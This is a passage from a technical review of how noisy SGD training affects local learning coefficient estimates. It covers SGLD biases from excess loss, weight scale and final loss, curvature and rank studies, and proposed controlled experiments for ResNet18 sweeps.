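| Above the bottom of the steep basin | 10, 1, 0.1 | 0.00015 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

With the short chain, flatter curvature and excess loss each nearly halve the estimate, so they can't be distinguished from the estimate alone. A longer chain almost removes the error from flatter curvature, but it does not correct the error from excess loss, which grows in absolute terms as SGLD descends in more directions.

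Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained networks to find a goal on a small grid. In the last phase of training, the LLC estimate gradually declined in every run, while the network's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same behaviour. A gradual loss of curvature could also lower the estimate if the sampling chains were too short. Their sampler adapts its step size to each parameter, which should help it explore flat directions. However, the stable behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

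*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* finds a period in the training of a transformer on linear regression problems when the LLC estimate rises while the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian fall. The estimator is therefore not simply measuring the trace during this period. Its output could still depend on the number of directions whose curvature is above a threshold, because that number can rise while the few steepest directions become flatter.

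### Negative estimates and the cost of discarding them

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, takes a negative LLC estimate to mean that the starting point is not a minimum. In the quadratic calculation, an estimate is negative when the excess loss outweighs the rise that SGLD would otherwise cause.

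A true local minimum can also give a negative estimate if the walk leaves its basin. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) documents such escapes in a very small network. At low-loss critical points (where the gradient is zero), the estimates were close to theory. From higher-loss critical points, some walks moved to a different configuration with lower loss, and the estimates became negative. The cause was an unsuitable step size. The step size was the same throughout the study because the critical points SGD would visit could not be predicted.

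For its more careful estimates, the study ran ten chains from each critical point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the start. It also chose the step sizes by hand so that most chains would pass. This rule catches escapes well, but it can miss a lot of excess loss in a large network. In a quadratic basin with an LLC of 2,000, nβ times the samples' loss above the minimum has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of only about 45. With nβ = 4,621 and exact losses, the chain would break the 5% rule only once the excess loss reached about 0.42. By then, the bias would have lowered the estimate by 96%. Estimates can therefore be heavily biased even when none of them are negative.

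Discarding negative estimates can distort the averages. Suppose that quiet runs return 60 on average and noisy runs 20, both with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 20. Discarding the negative values removes about 16% of the noisy results and almost none of the quiet ones, which raises the noisy average to about 26 and shrinks the gap from 40 to 34. The remaining noisy runs are also no longer a random sample, because runs that happened to stop near the bottom are overrepresented.

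Changing the sampler to avoid negative values can exaggerate the trend instead. Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step or a shorter chain, but warn that either may leave the region underexplored. Halving the step size at the same chain length halves x, and with it the contribution of every flat direction. Doing this only for the noisy endpoints lowers their estimates even where the geometry is identical. It is better to keep the negative values, report how many there are for each training setting, and give the averages with and without them.

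A stronger γ can prevent escapes, but it does not remove the bias from excess loss. Under perfect sampling, a direction's contribution becomes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) − nβΔL [1 − γ²/(nβh + γ)²]

For directions much flatter than γ/(nβ), both terms are small, but the ratio of the bias to the first term is twice what it would be without localization. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* calls it surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum. It suggests that the estimates may describe a different loss function, for which the current parameters are a critical point, but this idea remains untested.

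### Checks at the endpoint

If two estimates differ by more than nβ times the training loss, something other than excess loss must account for part of the difference. This can already be checked using published training losses.

The start of the loss trace (the loss at each SGLD step) can provide further evidence. If SGD left a lot of excess loss in steep directions, the trace will dip before it rises. With the ResNet18 settings, excess loss in a direction of curvature 10 decays over about 100 steps, while flatter directions take much longer. Experimenters normally discard this part of the chain, so they should check it for a dip before doing so. The absence of a dip proves little, because the loss in a direction falls only when the excess there is more than 1/(2nβ).

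The end of the trace should be flat. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate, and such a slope can be hard to see. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions in each tenfold range of curvature. Making the chain ten times as long would then add 500 to the estimate, yet the loss would rise by only about 0.005 over the last 300 steps of a 3,000-step chain. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, a minibatch of 2,048 gives fluctuations of about 0.02, which would hide the slope. Repeating the estimate with chains two and four times as long is a more sensitive test than looking at the slope. If the gap between quiet and noisy runs narrows as the chains lengthen, part of the gap came from incomplete exploration.

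The most direct test for excess loss is to remove it by running gradient descent from the endpoint on the full training set, which has no minibatch noise, and then estimating the LLC again with the same SGLD settings. After a descent with ten times the training time of the SGLD chain, the bias remaining in any direction is at most 3.5% of nβ times the excess loss SGD left there. Very flat directions keep most of their excess loss, but the chain is too short to descend far in them, so they add little to the bias. For the ResNet18 settings, such a descent takes about 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, if no curvature exceeds 20. Each step is one pass through the data, so the descent takes about as much compute as another LLC estimate, which requires 123 passes. Sharper endpoints need a lower learning rate and more steps.

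All the networks should undergo the same descent, and the results should include the loss before and after it. If the noisy runs' estimates rise to match the others, excess loss explains the trend. If the gap remains, excess loss does not explain it, but a difference in curvature still could. The descent should be no longer than necessary, because further training at low cross-entropy can itself reduce the curvature.

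The experimenter can test for bias from excess loss by changing nβ, without moving the endpoint. Doubling nβ and halving ε keeps x the same, so each direction is explored as fully as before, but the bias doubles. If the loss is quadratic over the region sampled, twice the original estimate minus the new one gives the value without excess loss. The experimenter should also double the SGLD batch size, to keep the minibatch noise in proportion to the noise that SGLD adds. In the three-direction example, the third endpoint's estimate falls from 0.58 to 0.08, and the correction gives 1.08, the value at the bottom of the same basin.

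For these comparisons, random variation between estimates must be small. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reduces this variation by using the same sequence of SGLD noise and minibatches at every checkpoint. The same method would suit estimates made before and after a descent.

Another option is to measure changes in the network's outputs instead of its loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of parameters whose predictions stay close to those of the trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. This divergence is zero at the endpoint and cannot be negative, so the endpoint is always a minimum, wherever training stopped, and the method avoids the excess-loss bias. It also needs only a few samples, while SGLD may need many passes through the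 data to settle. However, the volume at a fixed tolerance depends on curvature as well as degeneracy, so it does not isolate the LLC.

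## Training length, final loss and weight scale as rival explanations

A noise-free descent can bring every network to the bottom of its basin, but the noisier runs may still have trained for longer, come closer to zero loss or ended with larger weights. Each of these differences can change the LLC estimate even if noise does not bias SGD toward degenerate parameters.

### How much training each run received

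The next table lists the ResNet18 runs from least to most noisy, with each run's training time (steps × η/(1−μ)) and number of passes through the training images.

| Sweep | Training time | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 150 to 6,000 | 307 |
| Momentum | 1,000 to 10,000 | 205 |
| Batch size, from 1,024 down to 16 | 1,000 | 2,048 down to 32 |
| Learning rate, with μ = 0.9 | 1,500 to 60,000 | 307 |
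| Batch size, with μ = 0.9 | 10,000 | 2,048 down to 32 |

The noisiest run has 40 times the training time of the quietest in the learning-rate sweep and ten times in the momentum sweep. All runs in the batch-size sweep have the same training time, but the noisiest trains on each image only 32 times.

The existing checkpoints would allow some comparisons at equal training time. Runs with learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 reach a training time of 1,000 after 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000 steps, respectively. Runs with momentum of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 reach it after 20,000, 10,000, 4,000 and 2,000 steps. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at every one of these points. The noise scale varies fourfold across the learning rates and tenfold across the momentum values. If the noisier runs still have lower estimates at these points, training time cannot explain the difference.

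Networks trained for the same length of time can still reach different losses. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to test which properties of a network predict its accuracy on new data. When they stopped training after a fixed number of steps or passes through the training data, some networks fitted it more closely than others, and the training loss alone could predict much of the accuracy on new data. They therefore trained each network until its cross-entropy reached a fixed value.

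### Why curvature shrinks as cross-entropy approaches zero

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that a network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin by which the network's output favours the correct class. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1−p).

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | p(1−p) |
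|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01005 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010005 | 0.000999 |

Near zero loss, the curvature with respect to the output, p(1−p), is almost equal to the loss. The curvature with respect to the weights is approximately p(1−p) times the squared gradient of the output, so if that gradient stays the same, a tenfold drop in loss brings a tenfold drop in this curvature.

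Longer training can lower the estimated LLC even if the LLC itself doesn't change. Suppose each example's margin z can grow independently and the margin's gradient has a fixed size. Each step then adds to the margin in proportion to e^(−z), so the loss eventually falls as one over the training time. A run 40 times as long would end with about a fortieth of the loss and curvature. If the SGLD chain is too short to explore these shallow directions, their contribution to the estimate also falls about 40-fold.

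*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell late in training on CIFAR-10 as the margins grew. The part of the curvature that comes from the gradients of the outputs kept rising, so the total fell by less than p(1−p) did. Gradient descent can increase the margins just by scaling up the last layer's weights.

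Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, reports the same link between weight size and curvature. One of his tests used logistic regression on MNIST, where the loss is convex, so differences in curvature come from the position on a single surface and not from separate basins. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.0005, which keeps the weights smaller, increased the largest curvature from 12.3 to 15.8 and the average curvature by about 30%. In contrast, stronger penalties gave lower estimates in the ResNet18 runs with L2 regularization, so curvature of this kind does not always determine the estimate.

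The argument from curvature also applies only to small perturbations, and SGLD perturbed the ResNet18 networks strongly. Suppose a network raises p from 0.99 to 0.999 by scaling up its outputs, which increases the margin from 4.6 to 6.9. Sampling then adds Gaussian noise to the margin, with a standard deviation proportional to the margin. The average rise in loss is:

| Noise relative to the margin | Rise in loss from p = 0.99 | Rise in loss from p = 0.999 |
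|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0051 | 0.0016 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The network closer to zero loss has the lower estimate when the noise is weak, because its loss rises less, but the higher estimate when the noise is strong, because its wrong predictions are more confident. The ResNet18 estimates of 2,000 to 8,000 correspond to rises in loss of 0.43 to 1.7, which fall in the strong-noise range. Further training could therefore have raised those estimates by scaling up the outputs, or lowered them by making the outputs more robust to noise.

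In the batch-size sweep, the effect of final loss on curvature probably opposes the reported trend. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at several batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The final training loss fell from 0.232 at a batch size of 256 to 0.107 at 1,024 and 0.017 at 8,192. If small batches also ended with a higher loss in the ResNet18 sweep, they ended with a larger p(1−p), which would raise their estimates under weak perturbation. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates for small batches. Excess loss has the opposite effect to curvature, so the final losses are needed to tell which effect is larger.

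### Weight scale in networks with normalization layers

ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and variance. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalized channel by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. Such weights are scale-invariant, and *AdamP* (Heo, Chun and colleagues, 2020) reports that they make up 95.5% of ResNet18's parameters.

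Rescaling scale-invariant weights changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC. When the weights are twice as long, a perturbation of the same size changes their direction half as much, so the curvature falls to a quarter. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) prove that the Hessian of scale-invariant weights is proportional to one over their squared length. They rescaled these weights in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose rapidly as the weights shrank, as predicted.

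Noisier training makes scale-invariant weight vectors longer. Rescaling such a vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step of plain SGD therefore adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length, where g is the minibatch gradient. Heo and colleagues show that momentum makes the length grow faster. At μ = 0.9, the squared length grows up to 19 times as fast for updates of the same size. Momentum also enlarges the updates. If successive gradients are uncorrelated, the two effects together multiply the growth by 100, as much as raising the learning rate tenfold would.

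A short calculation gives the possible size of the effect. Let r be the length of the weights and G the length their gradient would have at r = 1. The actual gradient has length G/r, so each step adds η²G²/r² to r². If G stays constant, then after T steps

r⁴ ≈ r₀⁴ + 2η²G²T

where r₀ is the initial length. Once growth dominates the initial value, r² is proportional to ηG√T. The curvature, which is proportional to 1/r², could then be up to 40 times lower at the noisy end of the learning-rate sweep and ten times lower at the noisy end of the momentum sweep. When minibatch noise dominates the gradient, G² is proportional to 1/B, so the batch-size sweep could show an eightfold drop. The real changes are probably smaller, because the gradients fade as the loss falls.

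Weight scale also matters for large perturbations. By the middle of the averaging period in the ResNet18 chains, SGLD has added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 to each weight, ignoring any pull from the gradient toward lower loss. ResNet18's widest layers, which hold more than half of its parameters, have 4,608 inputs per unit. A common initialization gives their weights a standard deviation of √(2/4,608), or 0.021, so the perturbation is about as large as the initial weights. If training doubled the norm of these weights, the perturbation would be half as large relative to them.

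The possible effects on the curvature, from the quiet to the noisy end of each sweep, are:

| Sweep | Through the final loss | Through weight scale |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Lower, if longer training brings the loss closer to zero | Lower, by up to 40 times |
| Momentum | Lower, for the same reason | Lower, by up to 10 times |
| Batch size | Higher, if small batches leave a higher loss | Lower, by up to 8 times |

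Of the three explanations, only weight scale shifts the estimated coefficient in the reported direction in all three sweeps. Differences in weight scale are also a consequence of SGD noise, so matching runs on training time or final loss would not remove them.

Batch normalization causes two further problems. In training mode, it calculates the mean and variance from the current batch, so a smaller batch also makes these statistics noisier. Smith and colleagues avoided this by always calculating them over groups of 64 images. The second problem is that the measured curvature can change greatly between training mode and evaluation mode, which uses stored averages. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, Granziol found that weight decay raised the largest curvature almost 30-fold in training mode and nearly 1,000-fold in evaluation mode. Lau and colleagues do not include the mode used during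 SGLD in their list of settings for ResNet18.

### Estimates after the training loss has flattened

Unequal training length matters more because some estimates keep changing after the loss looks flat. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the estimate falls long after the network has fitted its training examples. The network is trained with squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the output is constant, so shrinking p(1−p) cannot cause the fall. A change in weight scale or a move to more degenerate parameters could still cause it. Elliott and colleagues also observed a late decline in reinforcement learning, while behaviour was nearly constant.

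In Saghir and colleagues' small image classifiers, by contrast, the estimated local learning coefficient settled while the trace of the Hessian kept falling. Curvature can therefore fall late in training without noticeably lowering the estimate, perhaps because it falls in directions that contribute fully to the estimate or hardly at all.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares LLCs only within a single model at different points in training, on the hypothesis that the effect of sampling temperature does not confound these comparisons. Shrinking curvature could make that hypothesis false even within one run, because more directions fall below the estimator's threshold as training continues. Comparing runs with different learning rates requires the stronger assumption that the effect of sampling temperature is also the same across training settings.

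### How well the ResNet18 sweeps answer these objections

Most of the ResNet18 runs reached nearly zero training loss, and all three sweeps gave the same pattern. The curvatures could still differ between runs, because losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 both look like zero on a plot whose axis extends to 0.8, even though p(1−p) differs tenfold.

The agreement across settings is stronger evidence. Longer training cannot explain the batch-size trend, because every run in that sweep has the same training time and the noisy runs have seen less data. Weight scale could explain that trend, but the published curves do not include weight norms.

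Test accuracy offers a separate check on whether noise matters beyond its effect on training loss. In Smith and colleagues' equal-step experiment, a batch size of 16,384 gave less noise and a lower training loss than 2,048 (0.019 versus 0.058), but also lower test accuracy (92.5% versus 94.9%). More noise was not always better, since accuracy rose from 93.5% at a batch size of 256 to 94.5% at 1,024. The experiment included no LLC estimates.

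### A comparison that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have compared LLC estimates across noise settings at matched training loss. Two studies have matched loss across training settings, but they measured sharpness, weight norms and other quantities, not the LLC. Jiang and colleagues varied seven training choices over a grid and stopped every network at the same loss. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) did the same with 1,000 combinations of settings and ten seeds for each.

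A suitable experiment could use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen settings. Learning rates of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, and momentum of 0 and 0.5 give 18 combinations. Their noise scales span a factor of 32 but take only six values, and the two middle values each occur in five combinations. If the noise scale determines the estimate, the five combinations at each of those values should give the same estimate. Ten seeds per combination would need 180 runs, fewer than the 230 that Lau and colleagues' design requires.

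The experimenter could summarize the results using a method from Jiang and colleagues, who calculated rank correlations among networks that differed in only one setting and then averaged them. This keeps one influential setting from dominating the result. In their example, a measure that tracked only network depth had an overall rank correlation of 0.362 with generalization, but an average of only 0.11 when they considered each setting separately.

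Each run would continue until its cross-entropy over the whole training set reached 0.02. Full-batch gradient descent, with the same small learning rate for every network, would then lower it to 0.01. The full-batch stage removes optimizer noise, and stopping every network at the same loss limits differences in fit.

Networks with equal average loss can still differ in curvature. An average loss of 0.01 can mean that every example has p = 0.99, or that 0.2% of examples have a loss of 5 and the rest have almost none. The average of p(1−p) is about 740 times higher in the first case. Experimenters should therefore also report the average of p(1−p), and repeat part of the design with squared error as the training loss. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) instead trains with cross-entropy and measures sharpness with squared error. This is risky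 for LLC estimates, because a minimum of cross-entropy is generally not a minimum of squared error. Elliott and colleagues note that using one fixed loss function allows direct comparison of models trained with different settings, but that the estimate approximates an LLC only near a minimum of that function.

Before running SGLD, the experimenter can rescale the weights that feed each normalized channel to a common length without changing the network's output. Jiang and colleagues similarly merged the normalization layers into the preceding weights, because rescaling can otherwise change measures of sharpness. If the differences between estimates disappear after rescaling, weight scale explains them.

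Running full-batch gradient descent at each learning rate and momentum would show what these settings do without minibatch noise. Any trend would have to come from step size, momentum or training length. On a parabola, gradient descent with learning rate η and momentum μ diverges once the curvature exceeds 2(1+μ)/η. Without momentum, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2 lowers this limit from 400 to 10. At η = 0.05, raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 increases the limit from 40 to 76. The limit could therefore explain lower estimates at higher learning rates, but not lower estimates at higher momentum. Each full-batch step on CIFAR-10 takes as much computation as 98 steps with a batch of 512, so a subset of 5,000 images would be more practical.

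**Added noise at a fixed learning rate.** The most direct test would change the noise and hold the learning rate, number of steps and amount of data constant. One way is to split each batch of 1,024 images into halves with average gradients g₁ and g₂, and to replace the usual gradient with

(g₁ + g₂)/2 + a(g₁ − g₂)/2

The second term is zero on average and uncorrelated with the noise in the first. Adding it multiplies the noise variance by 1 + a², so a = 7.9 gives about as much noise as a batch of 16. Every run still makes 2,048 passes in 100,000 steps, and the normalization statistics always come from 512 images. If the estimate still falls as a increases after the shared finish and rescaling, noise has changed where training ends.

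The networks should keep the same order by estimated LLC when γ, nβ, chain length or the sampler changes. Hitchcock and Hoogland's comparison of two samplers at four step sizes is a model for part of this test. An estimator based on the variance of the loss would provide a further check. For a long chain at a minimum, (nβ)² times that variance equals the LLC, without subtracting the loss at the endpoint. Cai corrects this estimator for the extra variance that minibatches create. The variance estimator does not solve the problem of short chains, because a direction that contributes (1−e^(−x))/2 to the usual estimate contributes only (1−e^(−x))²/2 to the variance between chains.

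These controls all concern the estimate, so the experiment also needs a network whose LLC at the endpoint is known from theory. A two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs would suffice. If the correct product of its two weight matrices has rank 1, the matrices can't both have full rank in a perfect fit. A perfect fit in which one of them has full rank has an LLC of 50, and Aoyagi's formula gives 40 for the most degenerate fits. The ranks of the two matrices determine whether the LLC is 50, 40 or something in between.

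Training would use noisy labels, so that optimizer noise does not vanish at the minimum, and would end with a noise-free phase. If noisier training lowers the ranks and the exact LLC moves from 50 towards 40, noise has led SGD to more degenerate parameters. If the estimate falls while the exact LLC stays at 50, the trend is an estimator artifact.

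## Curvature and rank measured at the endpoints of noisy training

Several studies of noisy training measure the curvature of the loss or the rank of the weight matrices instead of the LLC. In most of them, noisier training ends at lower curvature, which fits the ResNet18 trend but does not establish a lower LLC. The lower curvature also weakens the objection that excess loss could have lowered the LLC estimates without any change of basin. The Hessian of a quadratic basin is the same everywhere in it, so excess loss cannot explain lower curvature.

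### Why lower curvature can leave the LLC unchanged

With a single parameter w, the loss cw² has an LLC of 1/2 for every positive c, while the loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4.

| Loss | Curvature at the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.0001w² | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| 0.0001w² + w⁴ | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1/4 |

For a loss of cw², the LLC stays at 1/2 even if c falls ten-thousandfold. It drops only if the curvature at the minimum is exactly zero, as it is for w⁴. Noise that flattens a direction may be moving the network towards w⁴ or only reducing c, and no measurement of the Hessian is precise enough to distinguish zero curvature from very small curvature.

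*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) measures sharpness from the Hessian and from the loss at perturbed parameters, and finds that the two can differ substantially in explanatory power. Using perturbations of different sizes would help here too, since doubling the perturbation multiplies the rise in loss by 4 for w² and by 16 for w⁴. But the factor is also close to 16 for 0.0001w² + w⁴ unless the perturbation is around 0.01 or smaller.

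The number of curved directions is more informative about the LLC than their steepness. If a smooth loss with d parameters has r nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum, each of the r curved directions adds 1/2 to the LLC. In the remaining directions the second-order term is zero, and so is the third-order term, since otherwise the loss would fall below its minimum on one side. The loss therefore grows no faster than a fourth power in these directions, and each adds at most 1/4. The LLC lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4.

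For ResNet18 this range is too wide to be useful. At a perfect fit under squared error, r cannot exceed the number of outputs the network has to match, which is 500,000 for 50,000 images and ten classes. The lower end of the range is therefore at most 250,000, while the upper end is always above 2.7 million because the network has 11 million parameters. The ranges for any two endpoints overlap, so even an exact count of curved directions would not show which endpoint has the lower LLC.

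### The largest curvature

Full-batch training without momentum often drives the largest Hessian eigenvalue up to the stability limit of 2/η and holds it there. To study minibatch training, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and η = 0.004, which puts the limit at 500. With small batches, the largest eigenvalue settled well below 500, at a level that rose steeply with batch size. Above a critical batch size, the increase slowed and the eigenvalue approached 500. Smaller batches also gave lower values in convolutional networks.

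Andreyev and Beneventano's explanation is that each step of SGD depends on the curvature of its own batch's loss. Suppose that two examples each have a curvature of 400, in perpendicular directions. The average loss has a curvature of only 200 in each direction, but a batch of one example has 400 along its own gradient. At η = 0.005, the stability limit 2/η is 400, so SGD with batches of one has already reached it, while full-batch descent could continue until the average loss was twice as curved. They call the average curvature of the batch loss along the batch gradient "batch sharpness", which settled near 2/η at every batch size.

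According to *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026), batch sharpness is close to 2/η at the final parameters but stays below it at a running average of recent parameters.

Andreyev and Beneventano only plot their eigenvalues, but Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) give numbers for a similar experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*. They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200.

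| Network and loss | Largest eigenvalue, full batch | Largest eigenvalue, B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, squared error | 207.8 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional, squared error | about 202 | about 131 |
| Convolutional, cross-entropy | about 14 to 18 | about 14 to 18 |

The last row is the most relevant to the ResNet18 sweeps, which also used cross-entropy. In that experiment the largest eigenvalue peaked at about 85 to 105, never reached the stability limit, and then fell sharply as the network fitted its few training images. Batch size made no meaningful difference to the final value. The ResNet18 batch-size sweep without momentum also used η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. If ResNet18's largest eigenvalue stayed as far below that limit, the limit cannot have caused the batch-size trend in its LLC estimates. The limit is much lower at the highest learning rates, so it could still have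 affected the learning-rate sweep.

These experiments also show that the noise scale does not determine the largest eigenvalue. In the fully connected network, halving the batch size from 100 to 50 doubled the noise scale and lowered the eigenvalue by about 5%. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 also doubled the noise scale but roughly halved the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2/η. If the LLC estimate followed the largest eigenvalue, it would respond far more to learning rate than to batch size.

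There is little reason to expect the estimate to follow the largest eigenvalue closely. A direction contributes about 1/2 to the estimate once its curvature is well above the estimator's threshold. With the ResNet18 estimator settings, a drop in one direction's curvature from 202 to 131 would lower the estimate by less than 0.01. The ResNet18 estimates differ by thousands, so the difference must come from a very large number of directions with lower curvature, which the largest eigenvalue does not describe.

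Two further results from Andreyev and Beneventano bear on the controls proposed for the LLC experiment:

- When they reduced the learning rate or enlarged the batch partway through training, the curvature began to rise again. A long noise-free descent before the LLC estimate could therefore erase part of the difference that noise had made. After a cut in learning rate, the largest eigenvalue still ended lower than if training had used the smaller rate throughout, so some of the difference persists.
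- Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients did not hold the largest eigenvalue below 2/η, but randomly reweighting the training examples did. Splitting each batch into halves and exaggerating their difference is a form of reweighting, so it should preserve the effect.

Neither Andreyev and Beneventano nor Liao and colleagues studied momentum. The eigenvalue settled at a level that also depended on the scale of the initial weights and the size of the data set, so there is no general formula for that level.

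### Curvature summed over all directions

The Hessian trace also includes curvature in the less steep directions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes a variant, the trace of G⁻¹H, which measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, where H is the Hessian. Like the LLC, this measure does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

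In its exact form, this measure would be closely related to the LLC. When a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, H equals G. The trace of G⁻¹H, excluding the flat directions where G has no inverse, then equals the number of curved directions. This number is twice the LLC wherever all the other directions are completely flat.

Ahmed and colleagues compute a different quantity, using only the diagonals of the two matrices and adding a small constant to the Fisher entries to avoid dividing by zero. In their SGD runs, the result is always roughly 430 to 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace. This would happen if the constant were about 0.002 and larger than nearly all the Fisher entries. The measurements are therefore best read as Hessian traces, which depend on the scale of the weights.

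The learning-rate sweep used a batch size of 128 and one random seed. A fully connected network was trained on MNIST for 20 epochs, and a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 30.

| Learning rate | MNIST measure | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 measure | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 0.968 | 1,176,416 | 0.717 |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 0.981 | 386,314 | 0.807 |
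| 0.05 | 168 | 0.985 | 148,640 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 0.977 | 95,287 | 0.609 |

In a separate sweep at η = 0.01 with three seeds, reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 lowered the average measure from 71,656 to 388 on MNIST and from 802,797 to 128,412 on CIFAR-10. Both networks trained with cross-entropy, so batch size can matter under that loss, although it had no effect in Liao and colleagues' cross-entropy runs. Those runs fitted 5,000 images almost perfectly, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was still improving when training stopped.

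Because the number of passes is fixed, training time and the noise scale are both proportional to η/B. The final values from either sweep therefore cannot separate the effect of noise from that of longer training.

On MNIST, longer training could account for much of the trend. In one run with B = 32, the measure fell 80-fold with the same settings, from 15,232 after five passes to 190 after twenty. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss falls as predictions become more confident.

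The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain by training time. With B = 128 and η = 0.01, the measured trace rose during training, from 308,825 after five passes to 386,314 after thirty. After five passes, it was less than half the 802,797 that the B = 512 runs reached after thirty, although those runs had a similar training time (about 1.5 times as long at a constant learning rate). Noise therefore probably lowers the trace here, but the two networks may have had different training losses, which Ahmed and colleagues do not report.

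Even if noise causes the trace to fall, this is limited evidence for the LLC trend. When SGLD chains are short, the LLC estimate depends on the sum of the curvatures in flat directions, so the trace and the estimate can fall together for the same reason. For example, in Saghir and colleagues' comparison of natural gradient descent with SGD, the optimizer with the higher trace also had the higher estimate.

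### The rank of the weight matrices

Weight matrices of low rank often make a network more degenerate. Exact rank is of little use for trained networks because noise keeps almost every singular value above zero. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, instead measured effective rank. They divide the singular values by their sum to obtain proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

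exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A matrix with ten equal singular values has an effective rank of 10, and the number falls as a few values come to dominate.

In an experiment with DeiT-small, an image transformer trained on ImageNet with the Muon optimizer, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at all three learning rates tested (0.02, 0.04 and 0.08). Batch sizes ranged from 256 to 6,144. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which is used to compute attention scores, rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. The two largest batch sizes were each run with only one seed.

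Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a language model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, and this experiment separates batch size from training time better. Quadrupling the batch from 256 to 1,024 at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.59%. When they also quadrupled the learning rate, which keeps both η/B and training time constant, the rank rose by 0.28%, about half as much. Both increases are tiny, though well outside the variation between seeds.

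The paper's explanation is specific to Muon. Without noise, Muon learns strong and weak features at the same rate because it evens out the strength of its updates. Minibatch noise weakens this effect and makes the average update depend on the size of the gradient again, so the network learns strong features first. Under the paper's noise model, noise doesn't change the average update of ordinary gradient descent.

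A small test of ordinary gradient descent in the same paper is consistent with the Muon results. A two-layer diagonal linear network was trained to recover a vector with five nonzero entries out of 100, and full-batch training, single-example batches and added Gaussian noise all led to the same solution. The network started from very small weights, which already favour sparse solutions, so noise had little room to improve the result. The Muon results are still weak evidence about SGD.

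Effective rank has the same weakness as curvature. In the same two-layer linear network, with ten units in each layer and a correct product of rank 1, suppose the first matrix has ten singular values of 1 and the second has only one nonzero singular value, also 1. The LLC is 50. If nine of the first matrix's singular values shrink to 0.01, in directions that the second matrix maps to zero, the first matrix's effective rank falls from 10 to about 1.6, but the LLC is still 50. It drops to 40 only if the nine values reach exactly zero.

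An LLC estimate could still fall sharply in this example. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, shrinking the nine values makes 81 of the 100 curved directions ten thousand times flatter. An estimator that missed all 81 would return 9.5, far below the lowest possible LLC. Effective rank, curvature and the LLC estimate would all suggest greater degeneracy, even though the LLC had not changed.

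### Whether the trend has to be monotone

On MNIST, the measure fell as η increased to 0.05, then rose 22-fold at η = 0.1. The size of this reversal is uncertain because only one seed was run. At η = 0.01, the single-seed value of 7,629 was well below the three-seed average of 12,285 for the same settings, and runs at the edge of stability may vary more. Andreyev and Beneventano also describe the curvature suddenly spiking, dropping and then building up again. A single measurement could fall anywhere in this cycle, so averaging over several late checkpoints would be safer.

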